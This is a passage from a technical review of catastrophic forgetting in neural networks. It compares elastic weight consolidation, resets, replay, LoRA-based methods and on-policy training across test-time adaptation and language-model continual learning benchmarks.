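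Their remedy is to freeze the teacher at the source weights. On a long stream of changing corruptions, this prevented collapse and raised CoTTA's accuracy from 8.3% to 26.3%, compared with 16.8% for the unadapted network. On 20 repetitions of the ImageNet corruptions, it blocked useful learning and lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. PETAL uses the Fisher information to guide restoration, but this was not enough to prevent collapse on the changing corruptions, where it scored 13.1%.

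### Seven million images of changing corruption

Press and colleagues built a longer test, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual sequence of 15 ImageNet corruptions. Every image has two corruptions, and one gradually fades across successive images as the other grows. To keep the difficulty nearly constant, the benchmark uses combinations on which an unadapted ResNet-50 has about the same accuracy. CCC has three difficulty levels, with nine runs each.

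They also introduced RDumb, which runs ETA and resets the model to the source weights every 1,000 batches. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | 15 corruptions in turn | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Normalisation statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
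| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Tent, CoTTA and three other methods ended less accurate than the unadapted network at every level of CCC. ETA showed no sign of collapse on the shorter sequence but collapsed on the medium and hard levels. Among the methods that kept updating their weights without full resets, only EATA stayed more accurate than the unadapted network throughout. EATA differs from ETA only in adding the penalty, so the rise in accuracy from 1.1% with ETA to 35.4% with EATA on the medium level is strong evidence that the penalty prevents collapse. On the shorter sequence, the penalty slowed adaptation and lowered accuracy by two points.

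EATA did not succeed with every network. With a vision transformer, it scored 38.5% on the medium level and 8.6% on the hard one, below the unadapted transformer's 42.0% and 22.0%. RDumb scored 50.2% and 23.8%.

Resetting works because adaptation is fast. ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 200 batches, so a network that resets every 1,000 batches spends most of its time near its peak. Press and colleagues ran CoTTA with 0.1% of the weights restored per step, so each weight also returned to its source value about once every 1,000 steps. But the weights returned at different times, so at any moment most of them still carried accumulated errors, as did the teacher. A full reset removes all the errors at once. CoTTA also uses a different loss and learning rate, so this is only one likely reason for the difference.

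Resets are not a guarantee either. With a different transformer, Swin, RDumb scored 8.0% on the hard level and the unadapted network 9.3%.

### Strength and stream length

A regularization strength chosen on a short stream can be too weak for a long one. Press and colleagues tried EATA with strengths from 25 to 2,000 on four held-out corruptions, and 100 worked best. They then compared 100 with the original value of 2,000.

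| λ | Held-out corruptions | 15 corruptions in turn | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47.1 | 46.7 | 47.7 | 36.5 | 3.8 |
| 2,000 | 44.0 | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |

The weaker penalty gained about five points on the sequence of 15 corruptions and lost about five on the hard level of CCC.

A simple model shows why length matters. Suppose a weight's distance e from the anchor changes at each step by

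η(g + re − ke)

where g is a constant harmful push, r measures how much the push grows as the predictions get worse, and k is the stiffness of the penalty. Let η = 0.00025, g = 1 and r = 0.3, and compare k = 0.1 with k = 2, a 20-fold difference like the one between the two strengths. After 1,000 batches, the distances are 0.26 and 0.20, so the weak penalty looks harmless. After 117,000 batches, about the length of a CCC run, they are more than 1,700 and 0.59.

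The distance stays bounded only if k exceeds r, that is, if the penalty grows faster than the errors compound. Harder images presumably raise r, so a penalty strength that works on the easy level can fail on the hard one.

Raising λ from 2,000 to 3,000 and then 4,000 lowered the vision transformer's accuracy on the medium level from 38.5% to 27.8% and then 16.5%. An extremely strong penalty should hold the network at its source weights, which score 42.0%. The drop therefore suggests that the penalty was too strong for the learning rate and made the weights overshoot, as described earlier for labelled data. Press and colleagues do not report trying a lower learning rate with these values of λ.

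Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) introduce PeTTA in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*. The method detects when the network is moving towards collapse and adjusts the adaptation accordingly, instead of using a fixed setting. In later tests, it was cautious but not reliably safe. Sójka and colleagues measured its accuracy at 13.4% on their CCC stream, below the unadapted network's 16.8%.

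### Newer tests on long and recurring streams

Test-time adaptation still looks stable on short streams. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) cycled through six corruptions of CIFAR-10 for 256 batches and found no collapse with EATA or even with Tent. When a corruption returned, EATA's accuracy was within 0.1 points of its first result on that corruption. On CCC, 256 batches would be about 0.2% of a run.

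In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) re-ran many methods on CCC and on a stream that repeats four ImageNet corruptions 20 times. They also tested two kinds of reset with ROID, which repeatedly mixes the source weights back into the current ones. Full resets follow RDumb's schedule. Selective resets happen only when the predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes, and they restore only the layers nearest the output, usually about half the network or more. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

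| Method | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard | Recurring: first visit | Recurring: mean of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| CoTTA | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 | 18.8 | 34.4 |
| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 | 31.3 | 36.3 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| ROID, full resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 | 35.6 | 37.2 |
| ROID, selective resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 | 35.7 | 41.6 |

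EATA collapsed on the hard level here, although it had reached 8.7% in the earlier test. The difference may come from the images used to compute the importance scores. EATA's published code uses clean images, but Press and colleagues used the first 2,000 images of the corrupted stream, reasoning that the method should not have access to source data. A network is usually less confident on corrupted images, so its gradients and scores are larger and the same λ gives a stronger penalty. Lim and colleagues' results look like those of a weaker penalty, since EATA also did better than before on the 15 corruptions in turn (47.8% against 41.8%). Adding full resets to EATA raised its accuracy on the hard level to 11.1%.

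Full resets can lower accuracy. When Lim and colleagues examined RDumb on the hard level, about 40% of its resets did so, by an average of 11.6 points, and the network then took an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier accuracy. A fixed schedule also suits some streams better than others. On one hard ordering, full resets raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0%, but when each corruption lasted for a random length of time, they lowered it from 16.5% to 16.0%.

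### Protecting the source but not earlier targets

EATA sets its importance scores and anchor before the first target domain. If the network adapts to fog and then to night, the penalty pulls it towards the source weights rather than the ones that worked in fog, and the scores don't count a weight as important if it mattered only in fog. This differs greatly from ordinary EWC, which moves the anchor and adds new scores after each task.

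Preserving knowledge of the source domain can still help a network adapt to target domains. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that once a network begins to forget the source domain, it also adapts less well to new ones. Many methods do forget the source domain. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) tracked accuracy on that domain over 15 shifts and found that Tent, CoTTA and ROID lost increasingly more of it.

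Remembering an earlier target domain helps when that domain returns, although forgetting it matters less if the network can relearn it in 200 batches. Lim and colleagues add a second kind of Fisher penalty, anchored to an average of the adapted weights from before past resets. Its importance scores are a similar average of squared gradients, so the penalty protects what the network learned on the stream. On the twentieth visit to the recurring corruptions, it raised the accuracy of ROID with selective resets from 41.2% to 43.0%.

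Most of the improvement on CCC came from the resets. Averaged over the three levels, plain ROID scored 33.9%, adding selective resets without the second penalty raised this to 37.8%, and the full method reached 38.3%. Moving the anchor to adapted weights is risky because, without labels, those weights may contain errors. When Lim and colleagues delayed each reset, so that more corrupted weights entered the average, accuracy on the recurring stream fell. With the longer delay, ETA with selective resets averaged 28.3%, compared with 36.9% without a delay and 35.9% for ETA alone.

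A fixed source anchor has the opposite weakness, since the source network may be almost useless on the new data. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) calls pulling towards such a network "blind anchoring". It multiplies a uniform penalty by one minus the source network's normalised entropy, so the pull nearly disappears when the source predictions are close to random guesses, but stays at nearly full strength when the source network is confidently wrong.

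It is unclear how much the gate itself helps. With selective resets and other additions, the method had the lowest error in eight of nine tests. Without resets, it did worse than ROID in seven of the nine, including the hard level of CCC with a ResNet-50, where the source network was right only 1.3% of the time.

In the same experiments, resets hurt a vision transformer on the hard level. ROID scored 24.0% without resets, 23.5% with full resets and 16.0% with selective ones. Lim and colleagues found the reverse on that level, with scores of 14.3%, 25.7% and 28.1% respectively. Their runs used about 7.5 million images each, while the gating experiments used only 50,000. ROID probably had too little time to collapse in the shorter runs, so resets could remove useful learning without preventing much damage.

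## Experiments on pre-trained vision and language models

As in test-time adaptation, users who adapt a pre-trained model to their own tasks can usually get its weights but not the large, general dataset it was trained on. EWC therefore has to compute its first importance scores on substitute data, and SI cannot compute scores for the original training at all.

Storage is also a problem at this size. At two bytes per number, a model's eight billion weights take 16 GB. EWC's anchor and scores add 32 GB, and SI's running sum adds another 16 GB.

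Many users therefore train only a small addition to the model. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each weight matrix W and learns a change to it as the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses

W + AB

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, A has eight columns and B has eight rows, so together they have only 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Their product is the same size as W, but it can change W in only eight independent directions.

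### Applying the penalty to a low-rank update

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, combine the two ideas in EWC-LoRA. After each task, the method adds AB to the frozen weights and starts the next task with A set to zero. AB is then the whole change since the last task, and the penalty is

(λ/2) Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ (AB)ᵢⱼ²

The frozen weights serve as the anchor, so EWC-LoRA needs no second copy of them. However, it needs a score for every weight in W, because it computes the Fisher information from gradients with respect to the full matrix. In the example above, there are 256 times as many scores as adapter weights. Memory use therefore grows with the size of the model but not with the number of tasks.

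Scoring A and B separately would need far less storage, but it would ignore how they combine. Suppose a single weight change is the product ab, with a = b = 1 and a score of 1 for the product. The separate scores for a and b are then also 1. Doubling a and halving b leaves the product unchanged, yet the separate penalties add up to 1.25 (leaving out λ/2). Raising both from 1 to 1.5 changes the product by 1.25, so the penalty should be 1.56, but the separate penalties add up to only 0.5.

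Zheng and colleagues compared these choices on ten class-incremental tasks from CIFAR-100. They measured stability as 100% minus the average relative drop from each old task's best accuracy. They measured plasticity as the accuracy on a task just after learning it, expressed as a percentage of the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on that task alone.

| Scores | Final accuracy | Stability | Plasticity |
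|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83.0% | 87.6% | 98.9% |
| The same for every weight | 83.0% | 92.3% | 94.6% |
| Computed once, before the first task | 83.9% | 93.2% | 94.7% |
| Separate scores for A and B | 86.4% | 94.2% | 96.5% |
| Full matrix, updated after each task | 87.9% | 94.5% | 98.0% |

The scores computed in advance did little better than equal scores. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to noise from the frozen weights. Another likely reason is that they computed the scores on data from the upcoming tasks, so the penalty restricted the weights those tasks needed to change.

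EWC-LoRA used about 24 GB of memory during training, compared with 18 GB for ordinary LoRA. The network, a ViT-B/16 vision transformer, has about 86 million weights, so storing the scores takes only about a third of a gigabyte. Most of the extra 6 GB must be working memory for the full-matrix gradients. Ordinary LoRA took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to train on a CIFAR-100 task, and EWC-LoRA took nine seconds longer.

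### Accuracy, stability and plasticity

The main comparison uses four class-incremental image sequences. DomainNet has 345 classes in several visual styles, divided into five tasks. The other three sequences have ten tasks each, and one of them, ImageNet-A, consists of photographs that standard classifiers often misclassify. InfLoRA and SD-LoRA are rival methods that learn a separate adapter for each task. The figures are final accuracies, averaged over five runs.

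| Dataset | LoRA | InfLoRA | SD-LoRA | EWC-LoRA | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.0% | 86.3% | 86.8% | 87.9% | 92.8% |
| DomainNet | 69.8% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 73.5% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 64.9% | 74.4% | 72.9% | 72.9% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 40.0% | 50.8% | 55.2% | 59.9% | 65.0% |

On the first three datasets, EWC-LoRA closes about half the gap between ordinary LoRA and joint training, and on ImageNet-A it closes about four-fifths. Its average gain over ordinary LoRA is 9.1 points, more than half of which comes from ImageNet-A. Another competing method, CL-LoRA, outperformed EWC-LoRA by 5.9 points on ImageNet-R.

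This differs sharply from class-incremental split MNIST, where EWC did not help. The starting network probably explains much of the difference. Its pre-training covered about 21,000 categories, including those in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, so it could already tell many of the "new" classes apart. Even full fine-tuning without protection ended at 79.1% on CIFAR-100.

The next table gives stability and then plasticity, in per cent.

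| Dataset | LoRA | InfLoRA | SD-LoRA | EWC-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.6 / 98.9 | 94.8 / 95.8 | 91.9 / 98.2 | 94.5 / 98.0 |
| DomainNet | 81.3 / 97.9 | 83.8 / 97.3 | 82.5 / 98.7 | 91.5 / 93.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 78.6 / 99.6 | 92.7 / 97.3 | 91.8 / 95.6 | 95.6 / 93.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 85.6 / 97.6 | 88.6 / 72.7 | 88.6 / 92.1 | 89.5 / 92.8 |

On CIFAR-100, EWC-LoRA is about as stable as InfLoRA and as plastic as SD-LoRA. On DomainNet and ImageNet-R, it is the most stable and least plastic of the four methods. This trade-off helps its final accuracy on DomainNet, but on ImageNet-R, InfLoRA reaches higher final accuracy because it is more plastic.

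Ordinary LoRA's stability on ImageNet-A looks wrong. Its reported stability and plasticity imply about the same final accuracy as EWC-LoRA's, but its reported accuracy is 20 points lower. A stability of a little over 50% would fit that accuracy much better. If that is the correct value, the penalty prevented far more forgetting on this dataset than the table shows.

Zheng and colleagues also tested language models on four text classification tasks in three orders. With T5-large, EWC-LoRA averaged 76.4% and O-LoRA, which keeps the updates for different tasks orthogonal, averaged 75.0%. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the averages were 63.1% and 60.0%. These tests include neither ordinary LoRA nor replay, so they show that the penalty is competitive with other adapter methods but not how much forgetting it prevented.

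### One strength for four datasets

Zheng and colleagues tried values of λ from 10 to 10 billion and used 10 million for all four image datasets. They conclude that the method does not need to be tuned separately for each dataset. The result is useful because the best λ has varied by orders of magnitude in other settings, but their conclusion is too broad.

Zheng and colleagues chose the value of λ from a sweep on these same benchmarks. All four benchmarks share one pre-trained network and one way of computing the scores, which removes the main causes of differences in scale. When they computed the Fisher exactly instead of from observed labels, the best λ on CIFAR-100 fell to 100,000. They also varied other settings by dataset. The adapter's rank was 30 on DomainNet and 10 elsewhere, training lasted 5 to 50 epochs per task, and ImageNet-R used a different weight decay.

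The same λ also produced a different balance on each dataset, with plasticity of 98% on CIFAR-100 but 93% on ImageNet-R. A user who cares more about new tasks would presumably want a weaker penalty on ImageNet-R. The sweep supports using a λ found on one dataset as a good starting point for another, provided the network and code stay the same.

As λ rises, EWC-LoRA moves along a curve of increasing stability and decreasing plasticity. Zheng and colleagues see this control as an advantage over rivals, which they plot as single points, but rivals can have controls too. On ImageNet-R, lowering the rank of ordinary LoRA from 16 to 1 raised its stability from 74.2% to 82.0% and lowered its plasticity from 101.4% to 96.8%, measured against a model of rank 10. Final accuracy rose by 2.4 points, so a small adapter provides some protection against forgetting by itself.

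The decay factor γ had little effect over ten tasks. In single runs on CIFAR-100, values from 0.3 to 1 gave final accuracies between 87.5% and 88.2%. Even γ = 0, which in this version keeps only the previous task's scores, gave 86.6%.

EWC-LoRA starts with no scores, so the first task can overwrite anything the network learned in pre-training. This matters a great deal for a language model, whose users expect it to keep its general abilities, though not for benchmarks that test only the new tasks.

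### Keeping a language model's general abilities

In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) used EWC to preserve the model's existing abilities while training all two billion of its weights on Lithuanian web text. They computed EWC's importance scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, as a substitute for the original training data. They then tested the model in English and Lithuanian on seven benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

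Without the EWC penalty, accuracy fell sharply and was often below the original model's even in Lithuanian. EWC reduced the losses on all seven English benchmarks and improved results on five of the seven Lithuanian ones. The model kept its ability to solve school mathematics problems only when λ was above about a million. At λ = 10¹², the model barely changed from its starting point.

The better Lithuanian results make sense if the benchmarks depend on general reasoning that training on web text would otherwise have damaged. But Šliogeris and colleagues did not test replay or a lower learning rate. Their rate of 0.0002 is 20 times the rate used for full fine-tuning in the singular-vector study discussed below, so a lower rate might have prevented much of the damage. They also tested only five non-zero penalty strengths, spread over ten orders of magnitude, so their results show the useful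 range only roughly.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test that was closer to natural drift. They trained models with one and three billion weights on web pages from 114 successive monthly collections, from May 2013 to July 2024. Each model trained on the first collection for 110 billion tokens, then on each later collection in turn. They tuned each method on only the first ten collections.

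Training only on new months of data caused substantial forgetting of old web pages. Methods that changed only the loss, including EWC, did not prevent enough of this forgetting, and their performance plateaued. Replay combined with a learning rate that decreased over the sequence nearly matched retraining from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computation. EWC also needed more memory and time than replay, and Li and colleagues did not reduce its training data to compensate.

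Replay helped on mathematics and on NumPy, a programming library whose older documentation stays useful, but it hurt on Stack Overflow and PyTorch, where knowledge goes out of date quickly. A penalty should likewise hurt when old facts are wrong, because it protects the weights that store them.

### The singular-vector study

*Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes EWC among the baselines for a new method, SVC. SVC uses singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. It estimates how much changing each pair of directions would help the new task and how much it would disturb the model's processing of general text. It then trains all the strengths, but only the pairs of directions with the best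 trade-off between the two.

Wang and colleagues trained four models, each with seven to nine billion weights, on eight tasks in sequence. The tasks come from the TRACE benchmark and include summarising meetings, completing code and answering science questions. Each has 1,000 training examples. The team also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that was not part of the sequence.

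The table shows their results averaged over three task orders. Each entry gives the final score on the eight tasks, followed by accuracy on GSM8K. Replay revisits 1% of the old examples after each task.

| Model | Fine-tuning | EWC | Replay | LoRA | SVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 29.7 / 3.4 | 34.7 / 4.0 | 40.0 / 2.9 | 40.8 / 34.1 | 49.8 / 50.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 17.3 / 1.4 | 18.4 / 1.7 | 26.2 / 1.5 | 44.2 / 21.0 | 47.3 / 37.1 |
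| Gemma2-9B | 34.3 / 4.2 | 38.1 / 3.9 | 41.2 / 3.0 | 51.2 / 44.6 | 53.7 / 74.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.3 / 21.6 | 47.8 / 21.5 | 48.7 / 11.4 | 47.8 / 70.9 | 57.2 / 71.2 |

EWC hardly differs from unprotected fine-tuning. Across all 12 combinations of model and order, it scores an average of 2.4 points higher on the eight tasks and 0.1 points higher on GSM8K. More than half of the gain on the eight tasks comes from one combination, Llama3-8B in the third order.

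Wang and colleagues ran EWC only with λ = 0.5, so their results cannot show whether it failed because of the method or the penalty strength. Other studies of pre-trained models needed values in the millions. Those values do not transfer directly, since the programs compute importance scores differently, but a negligible penalty would produce the near-identical results they found with and without EWC. Testing a range of λ values could separate the two causes. If EWC still failed when λ was high enough to slow new learning, the importance scores would be at fault.

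The GSM8K results are also limited because EWC's scores came from the tasks in the sequence. Nothing therefore protected mathematics during the first task, whatever the value of λ. SVC used 30,000 samples of general text and code to estimate which changes would be harmful. Computing EWC's first scores on the same samples would have made the comparison fairer.

LoRA's much higher GSM8K scores suggest that choosing between full and low-rank updates matters more here than adding a weak penalty. But LoRA does not reliably prevent forgetting. On Gemma2-9B, it kept 73.1% on GSM8K in one task order and 3.9% in another. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026) also found catastrophic forgetting after ordinary LoRA training, in a model that retrieves skills for AI agents.

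An ablation of SVC supports the idea behind importance scores. Wang and colleagues trained the same number of directions each time, but chose those with either the highest or the lowest estimated harm to general text. GSM8K accuracy was 2.7% with the highest-harm directions and 51.4% with the lowest-harm ones. The harm from changing a network therefore depends strongly on where the change is made, and directions that combine many weights may be a better unit for measuring this than single weights.

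### Lower learning rates and on-policy training

Forgetting can also depend on where a model's training answers come from. Supervised fine-tuning uses answers from people or other models, while on-policy training, such as reinforcement learning, uses the model's own answers. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, with equal or better results on the new task. They attribute this to the on-policy data.

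In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the model's original and updated predictions on the new task. Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions that keep this divergence small. EWC's penalty has a similar effect, but it approximates the KL divergence on old inputs and requires stored importance scores.

Joshi and colleagues argue that on-policy training has an advantage over supervised fine-tuning largely because the latter is poorly tuned. They repeated the worst case of forgetting from *Retaining by Doing*, in which Llama-3.1-8B was trained on MMLU. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched the gain from reinforcement learning, and the model lost essentially none of its earlier abilities. When they trained a model on science questions and then on tool use, lowering only the learning rate and batch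 size for the second task preserved performance on the first.

They then chose settings for both kinds of training based on the sum of accuracy on the new task and average accuracy on nine kinds of earlier ability. With these settings, supervised fine-tuning was competitive with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model that is given the correct answer guides the model's own attempts. But self-distillation worked over a wider range of settings. Choosing settings this way requires tests of the old abilities but not the old training data, and it stores nothing per weight. Any claim for EWC on a language model should therefore include a fine-tuning baseline tuned this way.

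In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used on-policy reinforcement learning and LoRA to train a pre-trained model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. Forgetting was already almost absent in this setting. The table gives the average final success rate and forgetting, both in percentage points, on three sets of tasks. Negative forgetting means that performance on old tasks improved.

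| Tasks | Fine-tuning: success | Fine-tuning: forgetting | EWC: success | EWC: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial arrangements | 81.2 | 0.3 | 66.1 | 0.7 |
| Different objects | 93.2 | 1.0 | 82.6 | 0.1 |
| Long sequences of actions | 89.8 | −2.4 | 86.6 | 0.8 |

There was almost no forgetting for EWC to prevent, so it only slowed learning. The size of the performance loss reflects the search for λ more than the method, because Hu and colleagues only tried values within a factor of ten of those published earlier. EWC becomes fine-tuning as λ approaches zero, so a wider search should have found a setting that did about as well as fine-tuning. Forgetting increased significantly when they removed on-policy training, LoRA or the large pre-trained model, so the penalty might be more useful in those cases.

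### Replay, and what to do without old data

Replay can combine old data with the benefits of on-policy training. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep a small set of questions from old tasks. After each task, the model answers them again, and the method replays the best answers alongside the next task's data. They tested this on TRACE with 5,000 examples per task. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, with replay equal to 1% of the new data. The last column is the average change in score on old tasks since the model learned them.

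| Method | Final score | Change on old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 55.0 | −13.9 |
| Ordinary replay | 62.6 | −4.3 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2 | −1.0 |
| On-policy replay | 65.5 | −2.3 |

Two other models with eight billion weights showed the same pattern. Replaying the model's worst answers worked less well than ordinary replay, so the model's own outputs need some check on their quality. EWC was not in this comparison, and the scores in the singular-vector study come from different models and training sets. But replaying 1% of the old data removed more than two-thirds of the forgetting, so replay is a strong competitor to EWC wherever a developer can keep even a few examples.

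Replay mostly preserves performance on the kinds of data being replayed. In the singular-vector study, it reduced forgetting of the eight tasks, but GSM8K scores were no higher than after fine-tuning alone. Preserving general abilities requires replaying general data. Marek and colleagues found that replaying pre-training data greatly reduced forgetting, and that keeping the model's predictions on those data close to its original predictions worked better than training on the text again.

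EWC therefore remains competitive in a fairly narrow set of cases, where the developer cannot keep old examples, the model must not grow with each task, and there is enough memory for one score per adapted weight. EWC-LoRA provides the best evidence for this. When replay is possible, it performs better in the largest direct comparison, and when careful tuning or on-policy training already prevents forgetting, the EWC penalty helps little. SI is mostly untested in this setting. *Continuous Learning for Children's ASR* (2025) applies both methods to speech recognition, but the language-model studies above test only EWC.

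Replay may be possible even without the original data. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) has a language model generate text without any prompt, then mixes that text into the new training data. The same text could be used to compute EWC's first importance scores. The true Fisher requires outputs sampled from the model's own predictions, as unprompted text is, so averaging squared gradients over this text would avoid the need for both the original data and the labels that distort the empirical Fisher. The scores might still fail to reflect abilities that rarely appear in unprompted text, such as solving mathematics problems. A test could compare them with scores computed on MMLU and on general web text, with λ tuned separately for each.
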